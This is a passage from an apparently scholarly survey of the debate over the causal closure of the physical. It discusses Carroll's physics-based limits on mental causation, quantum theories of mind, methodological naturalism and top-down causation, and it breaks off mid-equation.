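A particle that affects neurons must interact with electrons or nuclei. In quantum field theory, if a particle can scatter off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, can produce that particle when they collide. A relation called crossing symmetry links the probabilities of the two processes. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collided electrons and positrons and measured how the Z boson, a heavy particle, decays. Any unknown light particle would have given the Z boson another way to decay. They expressed the result as a number of kinds of neutrino and found 2.9840 ± 0.0082, which rules out anything beyond the three known kinds.

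Collider experiments rule out unknown particles with masses below about 4 × 10¹⁰ electron volts that interact with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one interacts with an atom in the body. Particles too heavy for colliders to produce could exist, but astronomers would have noticed if their total mass exceeded that of dark matter, which limits them to about three per litre.

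The limit on a new force's strength depends on its range. Above a tenth of a millimetre, it must be weaker than gravity, which is negligible between objects the size of people. At a micrometre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is still only 10⁻²⁷ times the strength of electromagnetism. At atomic distances, it must be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism. Carroll concludes that ordinary electrical forces would overwhelm any such force.

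*Relative Reality* (2025) nevertheless proposes adding a "qualia force" to the four known forces, which would make qualia (the felt qualities of experience) physical causes. If an ordinary field produces this force, Carroll's limits apply to it. If the force acts only in conscious beings, it falls outside effective field theory and so escapes those limits. The proposal is also meant to preserve closure, but it does so only by calling the new force physical. On Papineau's reading, "physical" excludes whatever is essentially mental, so closure rules out a force made of felt qualities.

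### Changing the known laws

Someone who believes in mental influence could instead suppose that the known particles behave differently in brains. Carroll writes down several such changes to show what each would involve.

One is a change to the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum outcomes. Each possible outcome a has an amplitude ψ_a, and its probability is p(a) = |ψ_a|². The altered rule would be

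p(a) = f(ψ_a, M_a),

where M_a is some mental feature of the situation. Someone's thoughts could then change the rates of chemical reactions in their brain, while experiments on unconscious equipment continued to confirm the usual rule. The cost is that a defender must explain what M_a is, how it changes over time and what the function f is. Carroll regards this as a "wild modification" of physics and not as a loophole in it.

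Particle masses and charges might also depend on the situation:

m_n → m_n(S), q_n → q_n(S).

Here n labels the kind of particle, and S is the physical and mental situation. The rates of electrochemical processes depend on these quantities, so changing them would change what neurons do. But if electrons became heavier whenever someone made a decision, energy would not be conserved unless the extra energy came from some mental source. Noether's theorem links energy conservation to laws that stay the same over time. A defender of this proposal would have to describe the mental source and how it exchanges energy with matter.

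Another possibility is that electrons have mental states of their own. Panpsychists hold that consciousness is present in the basic constituents of matter, and they sometimes compare it to electric charge. Carroll imagines electrons that can be either "happy" or "sad". In quantum field theory, the number of states a particle can have affects how often it scatters, and experiments show that electrons have two spin states and no others. Extra mental states would contradict those experiments. If every electron were happy, there would be no contradiction, but there would also be no mental difference between electrons to affect their behaviour. Mental states might not count in the calculation as physical ones do, but then it is unclear what they are like.

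Only the proposal about electron states conflicts with existing measurements. Carroll admits that existing data do not rule out changes to the laws that occur only in complicated systems. He objects that physics gives no reason to expect such changes, and that anyone who proposes one should state it as precisely as the equation it would replace.

### Do the results extend to brains?

Particle physicists usually collide a few particles at a time, but a brain contains about 10²⁷. Perhaps new laws apply only to large and complicated arrangements of particles. This would be strong emergence, which Broad expected to find in chemistry.

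Carroll answers that a brain is not crowded by the standards of particle physics. He measures it in units of the electron's Compton wavelength, a natural length scale for the electron, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres. A brain of 1,260 cubic centimetres has room for about 10³² cubes of that width, so it has fewer than 10⁻⁵ particles per cube. Almost all of the brain is therefore too far from any given electron to affect it noticeably.

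Strong emergence also conflicts with locality. If an electron behaves differently because it is part of a brain, its behaviour depends on how distant particles are arranged, beyond any effect of the fields that reach it. This is why Carroll thinks strong emergence is "entirely incompatible" with effective field theory. He is more open to something like it among larger things, such as bacteria, which express different genes depending on how many other bacteria are around. Unlike an electron, a bacterium has internal parts that can register its surroundings.

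Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, show what a law of the kind the objector needs would look like. If aᵢ is the state of one particle and a is the state of the whole system, then

aᵢ(t + Δt) = self term + interaction term + σᵢ[a(t)] × new term.

The self and interaction terms are the usual ones. The "filter function" σᵢ is zero when only a few particles interact and becomes nonzero when atoms form something like a brain, so collider experiments could never detect the new term. Carroll and Parola accept that the new term is logically possible, but they see no reason in physics to believe in it and many reasons to doubt it. A full theory would have to be stable and respect conservation laws, at least within experimental limits.

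They give two versions of this law. If the new term depends only on the physical state of all the particles, the Core Theory is wrong about brains but closure is still true, because physical causes still determine what happens. Closure fails only if the new term also depends on something that the physical state does not fix, such as an independent state of mind.

The objection about numbers is weaker than it looks, since physicists have tested quantum mechanics on more than collisions, as Heitler and London did with the hydrogen molecule. A law that depended on the number of particles alone should already have appeared in ordinary matter. A law that depended on how a brain is organised is harder to dismiss, because nobody can solve the equation for a brain and compare the result with a real one. One loophole Carroll lists in his argument is that particles might produce a force when arranged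 as a brain but not when arranged as a cantaloupe. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully.

Carroll also says that his argument presumes from the start that the world is physical. This invites Tiehen's complaint that closure depends on physicalism for its support. But a dualist can accept the limits on new particles and forces, because they come from experiments. Carroll needs physicalism only for the further step of ruling out anything non-physical that acts only in brains. A dualist rejects that step, and Carroll's evidence does not prove it, though it does show how exceptional the mind's influence would have to be.

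Some physicists question the argument on other grounds. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), most physicists probably accept only weak emergence, in which the behaviour of a whole follows in principle from that of its parts, but George Ellis and Barbara Drossel argue that strong emergence occurs even in solids. *Fundamental Physics and Middle-Sized Dry Goods* (2025) doubts that their arguments succeed and suggests that the dispute rests on an unclear idea of "reduction". *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) treats strong emergence in consciousness or society as outside the scientific method. This claim is too strong, since physicists could test Broad's version of strong emergence.

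In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, Adlam (2024) argues that quantum field theory does not require large-scale events to depend entirely on small-scale ones. Physicists use renormalisation to relate descriptions at different scales, and Adlam argues that this mostly works in either direction. If so, the microscopic version of closure could be false. Adlam does not claim to have shown that it is false, and notes that mental events could be physical whether or not it is.

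### Carroll and Goff

Carroll wrote his paper in response to *Galileo's Error*, a book by the panpsychist philosopher Philip Goff. In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff defends two forms of panpsychism and denies that panpsychism requires any change to the Core Theory.

In one form of panpsychism, mass, spin and charge are kinds of consciousness. Physicists describe what these properties do but not what they are, much as someone could play chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. On this view, consciousness affects matter whenever charge does. Carroll replies in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* with the example of a cup on an iron table. A wooden table would hold the cup up just as well, so the iron does not explain why the cup stays up. Likewise, he argues that if the same equations hold in a world with consciousness and in one without it, people in both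 worlds say the same things about their experiences for the same physical reasons, so consciousness does not explain what they say. Goff thinks this begs the question by treating an account of behaviour as the full story.

Whoever is right, this form of panpsychism is compatible with closure, because every particle still moves as the Core Theory predicts. In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, Simpson (2024) proposes that the universe as a whole has a mind whose purposes explain the laws of physics. This proposal also keeps both the laws and closure.

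Goff's other form of panpsychism adds strong emergence. He imagines a superintelligence that knows the state of every particle in his brain and uses the Core Theory to predict what the particles will do. If strong emergence is true, some of these predictions will be wrong. But Goff denies that the Core Theory would need modifying. He says it would still correctly describe the powers that particles have in themselves, and a new neurobiological theory would describe the further powers that the brain as a whole contributes. Carroll rejects this, arguing that a theory of consciousness must either leave the dynamics of the Core Theory intact within its range or change them, and that Goff's changes them.

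Carroll has the stronger argument in this exchange. The Core Theory's equation takes the complete state of the particles and gives their complete later state, so if the particles end up somewhere else, the equation was wrong. Adding one law need not refute another, however. A magnet can lift a nail without refuting the law of gravity, because that law describes only one force among several.

Goff is more convincing when he says that neurobiologists will have to settle whether brains have such powers. One pixel of a typical brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons, and little is known about how cells carry out the brain's larger functions. Goff once accepted Papineau's inductive argument against strong emergence, but conversations with neuroscientists made him doubt that they would have noticed strong emergence by now if it existed. These gaps in knowledge are a reason to be less confident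 that new powers are absent, but they are not evidence that such powers exist.

### Quantum proposals

In textbook quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states. The wave function, which describes this combination, changes smoothly and predictably until someone measures the system, when it "collapses" at random to one definite result. Several writers have suggested that the mind acts at this point.

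Friedrich Beck and John Eccles made one such proposal in 1992. When a nerve impulse reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, it only sometimes causes the release of a chemical transmitter. *The beta-neurexin/neuroligin-1 interneuronal intrasynaptic adhesion is essential for quantum brain dynamics* cites measurements in which the probability of release was generally much less than one. Beck and Eccles suggested that release depends on quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier that it lacks the energy to get over, and that a conscious intention briefly makes tunnelling more likely. According to *Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness* (2023), Georgiev and Glazebrook later identified the tunnelling particle with a Davydov soliton, a kind of disturbance that travels along protein molecules.

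An intention that shifts the odds of release is incompatible with closure whatever the particle is, just as in Papineau's case of the radioactive atom. *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws* (2024) adds that changing the probability of tunnelling would require changing the forces involved or supplying energy, which would violate conservation laws. It suggests instead that the mind selects outcomes without changing their probabilities. For example, if tunnelling succeeds once in a billion attempts, the mind could make that success come early.

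This doesn't save closure either. As the paper acknowledges, the observed frequencies would then differ from the expected ones. Someone who knew about the intention could predict the release better than someone who knew only the physical facts. If the mind's choices always matched the physical odds, nobody could detect them, but intending to raise an arm would not make the arm any more likely to go up.

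*Hylomorphism and the causal closure of the physical* (2026) faces a similar problem. It restates closure to exclude only extra forces, so higher-level structures can influence which of several physically possible outcomes occurs. But if these structures change the probabilities set by microscopic circumstances, the microscopic version of closure is still false.

Stapp (2000), in *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*, relies on a different effect, the quantum Zeno effect, in which measuring a system repeatedly in quick succession tends to keep it in the same state. *Quantum Physics in Neuroscience and Psychology* describes how mental effort might make such measurements more rapid in the brain, and so hold a "template for action" in place until the intended movement follows. On this account, the mind alters how often measurements happen, and need not alter the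 odds of any single one. If physical circumstances don't determine how often measurements happen, they don't determine the chances of the movement, and closure is again false.

There are also doubts about whether the mechanism would work. Brains are warm, and their surroundings quickly destroy the superpositions that quantum effects depend on, a process called decoherence. Stapp maintains that decoherence does not weaken the Zeno effect. *Monte Carlo simulation of quantum Zeno effect in the brain* (2014) tests this by simulating a model brain with and without decoherence to find where the effect breaks down. *On a Model of Quantum Mechanics and the Mind* (2014) objects that in John von Neumann's account of measurement, which Stapp builds on, a physical system carries out the measurement. A non-physical mind would not be such a system.

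Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, examine Wigner's idea that consciousness causes collapse. They observe that physicists often reject it because it implies dualism, while philosophers reject dualism because it conflicts with physics. Neither reason works against someone who accepts both dualism and Wigner's idea, since collapse seems to be the kind of gap in physics that a non-physical mind could fill.

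In the simplest version, conscious states can never be in superposition. The Zeno effect refutes this version, because the brain would in effect be under constant measurement and could never change from unconscious to conscious. Chalmers and McQueen therefore develop a version in which collapse is gradual. They combine it with integrated information theory, which assigns a system a mathematical measure of consciousness. Different theories of consciousness make slightly different predictions about when collapse happens, and experiments with quantum computers could in principle test them.

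This proposal need not conflict with closure. If consciousness is a complex physical property, the proposal just adds one more physical law. If consciousness is non-physical but arises from physical states by law, those states still fix the chances of every outcome, but through a non-physical intermediary, as in Lowe's example of the pain and the grimace. The version of closure that includes the word "immediate" is then false, though a version that mentions only chances could be true. In both cases consciousness triggers a collapse but does not favour one result over another, so it is hard to see how a wish to raise an arm would make the arm go up. There may also be no gap for consciousness to fill, since on some interpretations of quantum mechanics physical processes trigger collapse, and on others, including the many-worlds interpretation, collapse never happens. Chalmers and McQueen explore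 their proposal without endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy for many-worlds.

Two recent papers argue in the opposite direction, from the effects of consciousness to changes to the laws of physics. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) argues that if qualia did nothing, people would talk about them as they do only if physics were fine-tuned, and concludes that qualia must affect how matter behaves. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) expresses "significant, if not overwhelmingly high, credence" in undiscovered laws about consciousness, partly because of William James's argument against epiphenomenalism. A physicalist can agree that experiences affect what people say about them without adding new laws, since physicalism treats experiences as physical causes. The argument for new physics therefore requires first showing that consciousness is not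 physical.

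## The case that closure is a working rule

On one view, closure is a rule that scientists follow rather than a result they have established. Neuroscientists, for example, look for physical causes in the brain without waiting for someone to solve the Core Theory's equation for it. Kim's phrase "indispensable methodological presupposition" is the best-known statement of this view. He had in mind a neuroscientist studying a complicated brain process, who surely does not believe that she needs immaterial souls to complete her account of it.

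Kim states closure as a doctrine about the world when he says that tracing the causes of any physical event, such as the collision of two stars, will never take us outside the physical domain. *The Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* remarks that Kim describes closure there without arguing for it.

### A neuron fires for no known reason

Suppose Kim's neuroscientist is recording from a neuron in a volunteer's motor cortex. The neuron produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse, and nothing in her recordings explains why. Under the rule, she looks for a physical cause. A cell that her electrodes don't reach may have stimulated this one. Heat may have jostled open a few channels that let ions through the cell's membrane. The electrode may have disturbed the cell or picked up a neighbour's spike. She can test each possibility, for instance by moving the electrode or using a drug to block signals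 from other cells.

The rule is useful because it gives the researcher a next step. The explanation "an act of will did it" doesn't suggest an experiment unless someone specifies when such acts occur and how much they change the firing rate.

Suppose none of her tests finds a cause. She cannot conclude that a soul caused the spike, because she has not examined every physical candidate. She also cannot conclude from the rule that the spike had a sufficient physical cause, because the rule is only a decision about where to look. She may still have good grounds for believing that it did, but they would come from evidence about neurons, such as the many others whose firing physiologists have explained.

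Gabbani (2013) argues in *The Causal Closure of What?* that philosophers often move from treating closure as a working rule to treating it as a doctrine. They present it as an empirical hypothesis but do not treat it as open to refutation. People explain each other's actions by citing conscious intentions, and nobody can yet replace these explanations with physical ones. Defenders of closure do not count this as evidence against it, and instead conclude that the explanations must reduce to physics or that the intentions cause nothing.

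Vicente compares closure with the guiding principles that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn found in scientific theories, such as Newton's F = ma. A physicist uses F = ma as a template for falling stones and pendulums, and works out which forces act in each case. A neuroscientist uses closure in much the same way, assuming that there is some physical cause and working out what it is. But F = ma arguably defines force, while closure doesn't define anything. Non-physical causes of physical events are conceivable, so someone who believes there are none needs a reason.

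Two possible reasons for adopting the rule do not depend on evidence. The first is that physicists aspire to explain everything in their domain, but people can fail to achieve what they aspire to. The second is that physics must be complete because it describes the most basic level of the world, but emergentists agree that it describes that level and still think that larger wholes act on it. Vicente concludes that only inductive evidence could justify closure as a premise in an argument for physicalism. Anyone who accepts that justification also accepts that closure is probably true, so they are treating it as more than a working rule.

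### The argument from usefulness

Someone might hope to get from the rule to the doctrine by a shorter route. A great deal of research rests on the assumption that physical explanations are there to find. Ney (2020), in *The Fundamentality of Physics*, gives the examples of explaining consciousness by ion channels, looking for the origin of life in thermodynamics, and supposing that some physical force must be driving the galaxies apart. Buhler sets out the resulting argument:

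1. When an assumption is useful in productive research, the best explanation is that it is true.
2. Scientists make discoveries while assuming that there are no non-physical causes.
3. So the best explanation of closure's usefulness is that closure is true.

Buhler replies that data gathered under an assumption cannot be evidence for it. He imagines a mathematician who assumes that all problems have mathematical solutions. She makes enormous progress in her field, but she would be wrong to infer that mathematics can solve the problems of friendship and politics. Her narrow focus explains her success, and Buhler thinks a similar focus might explain the success of physicists.

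Buhler's claim about data is too strong. In the 1840s astronomers assumed Newton's law of gravity when they inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. They looked where they had predicted it would be and found Neptune, which counted in favour of the law. Under the same assumption, they also inferred that a planet near the Sun was disturbing Mercury, but no such planet exists. Data gathered under an assumption can therefore support it or count against it, provided the search could have failed. Buhler goes on to grant that discoveries made under an assumption count in its favour, and denies only that they count for enough when another explanation is available.

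The mathematician is not a close parallel either. Her successes all lie inside mathematics, where nobody doubted that her method would work. Physiologists have applied their method to nerves and muscles, where interactionist dualists think the mind acts on the body, and have already explained a fair number of cases there, though not yet the hardest ones.

A more serious problem with defending closure as useful is that scientists do not need all of it. If they assumed only that physical causes account for nearly everything neurons do, they would run the same experiments and make the same discoveries. *A dualist theory of experience* describes a form of dualism that fits this weaker assumption. In this theory, experiences cause small departures from physical law in patterns of neural firing, and ordinary physical processes amplify these into movements of the body. The departures would be detectable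 in principle, but nobody can yet check for them. If the theory were true, neuroscience would have been about as successful so far, so its success is no reason to prefer closure to this kind of dualism, although it is a reason to reject cruder kinds.

The same article shows that someone can adopt closure as a working rule without accepting it as a doctrine. Its dualist author is "unimpressed by Closure's empirical credentials" but thinks it reasonable to adopt something like closure as a working hypothesis and to ask what form dualism should take if closure turns out to be true.

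Gabbani has a different objection to arguments from success. If physiologists found a mental cause, he expects that physicalists would classify it as a new kind of physical cause, so the findings could never count against closure. The objection is fair if "physical" means whatever scientists discover, but not if it excludes whatever is essentially mental, as in Papineau's preferred reading. On that reading, it would count against closure if neurons departed from their expected behaviour only when people intended to move, and nobody could describe the pattern without mentioning those intentions.

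Gabbani also says that physicists cannot investigate mental causes, so their absence from physics is no evidence against them. Yet he believes that without them the world would have been full of "unwritten books". Ink on a page is physical, so mental causes that put it there would have physical effects that a physiologist could in principle detect.

### Attitude, stance and temperament

If closure is something scientists adopt, perhaps physicalism as a whole is too. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen argues that materialism is a stance rather than a factual claim. By a stance he means a cluster of attitudes, which here includes a commitment to let physics guide one's metaphysics. In a passage that Gabbani quotes, he writes that philosophers keep choosing some general feature of physics to define what is material, and "Physics soon goes on to describe things that lack that feature".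 Materialists once thought of matter as solid stuff that moves when other solid stuff pushes it, but they remained materialists when physicists accepted forces that act at a distance, and later fields. Van Fraassen does not share the stance, but he thinks materialists would be more honest if they presented it as one.

Ney, who is sympathetic to physicalism, reached a similar view. In *Physicalism as an attitude* (2008), she treats it as an oath to let current physics alone settle what one believes to exist. In words that Buhler quotes, the physicalist swears "to go in my ontology everywhere and only where physics leads me". An oath is neither true nor false, so Hempel's dilemma about whether physicalism refers to present or future physics does not arise. In *Physicalism, Not Scientism*, Ney emphasises that an informed physicalist's picture of the world changes as physics does. For example,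 the Standard Model described neutrinos as massless until the late 1990s, when experiments showed that they have mass. Someone who took the oath in 1990 would have changed her mind about neutrinos without breaking it.

This is a good account of how many physicalists behave, but it creates a problem for the causal argument, which requires a true premise about what causes bodily movements. A promise to follow physics is not such a premise. The oath does not guarantee closure either. If physicists ever followed Wigner and put consciousness among the basic ingredients of the world, anyone who had sworn the oath would have to accept that. Ney herself defends closure as a factual claim, and the two views are compatible.

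Buhler uses the idea of an attitude less kindly. Since he finds no good arguments for closure, he suggests that a physicalist temperament explains why so many philosophers find it obvious. He borrows this idea of temperament from Thomas Nagel, who distinguishes people who long to live in harmony with the universe from people who, like Hume, are content simply to live in it. Buhler's examples include the biologist Richard Lewontin, who wrote in 1997 that scientists have "a prior commitment, a commitment to materialism". He also mentions a nineteenth-century club to which Helmholtz belonged, whose members reportedly promised to explain organisms by physical and chemical forces alone.

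Papineau answers this charge with his history, which presents naturalist doctrines as "closely responsive" to scientific opinion. Buhler replies that scientific opinion supports closure no better than its denial, but his reply relies on his induction from unsolved problems, the weaker of the two inductions.

Both sides can use Helmholtz's club as evidence. The members made their promise before physiologists had most of the evidence that Papineau relies on, as Buhler would expect. But the promise was risky. If nerves had required a special force, the members would have failed to keep the promise, and physiologists who had promised nothing would have seen them fail. Temperament may explain why Helmholtz and Lucretius accepted the idea early, but it is a poor explanation of why physiologists in general abandoned special forces over the following century, because their temperaments would all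 have had to change at about the same time.

### Methodological naturalism in court

An American court considered a closely related rule in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005). The school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, wanted biology students to hear about intelligent design, the view that an intelligent being designed some features of living things. Parents sued, and Judge John E. Jones ruled against the board, partly on the ground that intelligent design breaks the rules that limit science to "testable, natural explanations". He wrote that attachment to natural explanations is essential to science "by definition and by convention", relying on expert witnesses including the philosopher Robert Pennock.

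Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman (2010), in *How not to attack Intelligent Design Creationism*, agree that intelligent design has no scientific merit, but they think it is a mistake to reject it on the ground that science by its nature cannot deal with the supernatural. They call that view, which Jones adopted, intrinsic methodological naturalism, and they distinguish it from a provisory form. In the provisory form, scientists look only for natural causes because natural explanations have succeeded and supernatural ones have failed, and extraordinary evidence could change the policy.

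Their case against the intrinsic form begins with a clinical trial. Herbert Benson and colleagues tested whether other people's prayers helped patients recover from heart bypass surgery, and found no benefit. The trial seems to have been a sensible way to find out whether such prayers help. But if science could not deal with the supernatural, the trial would have been pointless, and its result would be no reason to doubt that prayer heals.

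A defender of the intrinsic form could reply that anything a trial detects is natural by definition. Boudry and colleagues point out that this reply concedes the point. If a designer who assembled part of a bacterium would count as natural simply because the work left traces, intelligent design no longer breaks the rule, and biologists have to refute it with evidence, as Boudry and colleagues think they should have been doing all along. Another critic, Koperski, in *Two Bad Ways to Attack Intelligent Design and Two Good Ones*, complains that Pennock's testimony relied on repudiated claims to brand intelligent design as pseudoscience.

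Some defend the intrinsic form as a practical necessity. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane said that when he set up an experiment, he assumed that no god, angel or devil would interfere with it. It is hard to see how anyone could trust a result without some such assumption. But the assumption can be limited to part of an experiment. Benson's team had to suppose that no angel was altering the hospital records, but they could still test whether prayer affected the patients.

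The provisory form also better supports an inference from scientific practice to a view of the world. *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* (2000) accepts that the practice does not logically imply that nothing supernatural exists, but argues that this is the only reasonable conclusion. It cites the success of the method, the amount of knowledge it has produced, the lack of any method for knowing the supernatural, and the resulting lack of evidence. The third ground weakens the fourth, because if no method could detect a supernatural cause, we would lack evidence whether or not such causes exist. Boudry and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they hold that scientists could have found supernatural causes and did not.

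Closure rules out more than methodological naturalism does. Someone who thinks that consciousness is non-physical but still part of nature, with regular laws of its own, can look only for natural causes and reject miracles, yet deny closure. The poor record of miracles and special creation as explanations therefore does not count against non-physical mental causes. Support for looking only for physical causes of behaviour has to come from research on nerves and brains.

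### Does closure make theories of consciousness untestable?

Kim called his presupposition indispensable, but Kleiner and Hartmann (2023) argue in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice* that it is disastrous for the science of consciousness, because no experiment could distinguish between two theories that obey it. They apply this argument to nearly all the leading theories, including integrated information theory and global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available.

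They begin with a definition. Let N be the set of physical events that natural science, present or future, explains, predicts or otherwise determines. Let P_T be the set of physical events to which a theory of consciousness T is committed, such as the firing of certain neurons. T obeys closure if every event description in P_T matches a description of the same event in N. In symbols, there is a one-to-one function

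ι: P_T → N.

The theory may use different words for these events but may not change or add to them. The proof then runs as follows.

1. Researchers must store or transmit the result of any experiment. A volunteer's report that she saw a face ends up as sound waves, ink on paper or magnetised regions on a disk.
2. Physical events fix the stored data. Two disks that are magnetised in exactly the same way hold the same data. There is therefore a function d that takes a set of physical events and gives the results that could occur in the experiment. According to theory T, the possible results are d(P_T).
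3. Describing the same events in other words does not change the data, so d(P_T) = d(ι(P_T)). Adding further events to a description that already includes the storage device does not change the data either, so d(ι(P_T)) = d(N).
4. For any two theories T₁ and T₂ that obey closure, it follows that d(P_T₁) = d(N) = d(P_T₂).

The two theories allow the same results in every experiment. This holds even when chance is involved, because d can give a range of possible results, and that range is the same for both theories. Kleiner and Hartmann call an assumption unscientific if it makes all theories that obey it indistinguishable by experiment, and they conclude that closure is unscientific.

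The steps follow from the definition, but the definition is too strict. N contains what natural science determines about the actual world, so P_T fits inside N only if T is right about every physical event it mentions. Suppose two weather forecasters both believe the weather is entirely physical, but one predicts rain tomorrow and the other predicts a dry day. At least one of them is committed to an event that is not in N, so by the definition she has violated closure just by getting the weather wrong.

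Theories of consciousness can disagree in the same way. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes recent tests of global workspace theory and integrated information theory, in which common experiments tested different predictions specified in advance. Two theories can predict different brain activity when someone sees a face without either theory changing the laws of physics, and a recording can show that one of them is wrong. Kleiner and Hartmann concede that experiments may reveal a theory's mistakes about physical events. Yet they hold that either experimenters secretly assume that the theories change physics, or the experimenters' conclusions are in doubt. The experimenters can instead say that they are testing claims about brains.

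A narrower problem remains even when two theories agree about every physical event in the brain. If one identifies consciousness with early activity at the back of the brain and the other with later activity that leads to a report, no recording will decide between them. *The measurement of consciousness* argues that declaring consciousness identical with neural activity does not help, because theories can still disagree about which activity it is. Similarly, *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) finds that experiments rarely settle disputes about what consciousness is, as opposed to what it does.

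Giving up closure would help in some cases. *Falsification and consciousness* notes that if experiences changed the brain beyond what its physical state predicts, researchers could test a theory by looking for those changes. But closure is not the source of the problem. Two dualists who deny closure might agree about every movement a soul produces in the brain but disagree about what the soul feels at the time, and no experiment could decide between them.

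The theorem might also seem to imply that theories of temperature are untestable, since they do not change the motions of molecules, yet physicists can test them. Kleiner and Hartmann reply that temperature appears in the statistical description of the molecules, so a different theory of how temperature depends on molecules would imply a different description. A physicalist can make a similar argument about consciousness. If consciousness is a brain process that helps to produce people's reports, a theory that identifies it with the wrong process will be wrong about how those reports are produced.

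Kleiner and Hartmann recommend that theories state how consciousness, "physical or otherwise", determines what people report. A physicalist can do this without rejecting closure, because a brain process can determine a report through ordinary physical causes. *The case for neurons* likewise allows that consciousness can make a difference to how a brain changes over time in both physicalist and non-physicalist theories.

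Researchers in this field can work without taking a side on closure. Kleiner's own framework in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* treats closure as an independent assumption that a modeller may make or leave out, so this field, at least, can do without Kim's presupposition. Even if the theorem were sound, it would not be evidence that closure is false, because it concerns the testing of theories that all assume closure. Physiologists could still test closure itself.

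## The case that the physical world is not closed

Most opponents of closure accept the findings of physics and physiology but think that something else also affects what happens. They seldom claim that anyone has recorded an ion moving without a physical cause. Some point to the surroundings in which particles act, others to form in Aristotle's sense, and others to a non-physical mind that affects the body without pushing on anything.

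### Constraints from higher levels

The cosmologist George Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, argues that the laws of physics settle what happens only in combination with constraints. In living things and machines, he thinks, many constraints come from higher levels of organisation, such as cells, people and societies. Nobody can change the law of gravity, but anyone can change how a pendulum swings by shortening its string. Ellis and Kopel (2019), in *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics*, write this as

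X(t₂) = H(C, X(t₁), t₂),

where X is the state of the system, C stands for the constraints and H for the dynamical law. In a textbook physics problem C stays the same, so each starting state has a single outcome. In an organism C keeps changing.

Their main example is the voltage-gated ion channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* explains that the protein changes shape in response to the voltage across the membrane, and so controls the flow of ions. The voltage is a property of the whole cell, but it results from the ions that the channels let through. *The principles of systems biology* describes this loop, the Hodgkin cycle, as a simultaneous interaction between the cell and its molecules. Ellis concludes that the cell controls its particles as much as they control it, and that a person's thoughts affect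 the cells.

*Quantum physics and biology* (2023) restates the idea using the Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's energy from which physicists calculate how the system changes. When a channel changes shape, its atomic nuclei move, and this changes the Hamiltonian for the electrons around them. In the paper's example, a woman named Sue sees a car accident and decides to call an ambulance. Nobody could have predicted her decision from the earlier state of every particle in her, because the accident happened outside her body.

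Ellis finds the same pattern in engineering. A cash machine will pay out only as much as the customer has agreed with the bank, so an agreement between people helps determine how electrons flow through the machine's circuits. The electrons still obey the usual laws, but in his view physics is closed only in combination with the biological or social context.

*Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (Ellis 2020) summarises a correspondence in which the physicist Carlo Rovelli objected to this. Rovelli agrees that smoking causes cancer and that people need such high-level explanations, but he points out that smoking is also an arrangement of particles. He imagines chess players on two planets with slightly different rules. On one planet, a player may castle after moving the king. The different rules lead to different games, but the rules can differ only if the players have different memories,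 which requires different synapses and so a different arrangement of particles. A change of context always involves a change in the microscopic state. Changing the cash limit also changes the microscopic state, because the bank's computers store the limit physically.

Sue's accident shows only that her body is not a closed system, which no one disputes. The cars and the light that reached her eyes were also physical. Rovelli claims that if one includes everything relevant, the initial microscopic state determines the later one, or at least its probabilities.

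Ellis calls this move the "whole universe gambit" and gives several reasons for rejecting it. Quantum events are random, weather is chaotic, and a virus can mutate unpredictably and change how whole societies behave. None of this counts against closure, which allows for chance and does not require events to be predictable. Ellis also argues that different arrangements of synapses could store the same memory, so the memory does not determine a unique microscopic state. But any actual brain has one particular arrangement, and that arrangement has its own effects.

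*Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (Butterfield, 2012) answers a more general argument of this kind. A cockroach and a daffodil can both be evolutionarily fit for entirely different physical reasons. A physical definition of fitness would therefore be a long list of alternatives, but one could still use it to deduce the laws of fitness from physics. Butterfield also accepts that "top-down" causation is real, but he describes four of Ellis's five types of it using ordinary microscopic dynamics, with many microscopic states grouped into each large-scale one. If he is right, one can accept top-down causation without denying closure.

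Ellis concedes to Rovelli that once the constraints at a given time are in place, microphysics fully determines the next step. If the constraints are themselves arrangements of particles, microphysics also determines every later step. To avoid this conclusion, Ellis would need a case in which a constraint changes for a reason not present in any particles anywhere, and ion channels and cash machines are not such cases. He replies that Rovelli has shown only that physics is "well posed", meaning that given starting conditions lead to a definite result, and that causation involves more than this. But a well-posed theory that covers everything physical is enough for closure in terms of laws.

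Ellis also argues from crystals. The laws governing electrons and nuclei are the same at every position in space, but a crystal's atoms sit at particular points. He infers that nobody could derive the crystal's behaviour from the microscopic laws alone, even in principle. This is true of the laws without a starting state, but closure concerns the laws and the starting state together. Gravity does not favour any direction in which a balanced pencil might fall, but a physical cause such as a slight draught can make it fall in one particular direction.

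### Form that selects among outcomes

Hylomorphism is Aristotle's view that a thing consists of matter and form, which modern hylomorphists usually call "structure". The philosopher Howard Robinson objects that they cannot both accept closure and believe that structure affects where matter goes. In *Hylomorphism and the causal closure of the physical*, Pinheiro da Silva replies that closure need only exclude extra forces, and that structures select among physically possible outcomes without exerting force.

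His main example is the fractional quantum Hall effect. Physicists confine electrons to a thin layer, cool them to an extremely low temperature and apply a strong magnetic field. The sideways conductance of the layer then takes values given by

σ = νe²/h,

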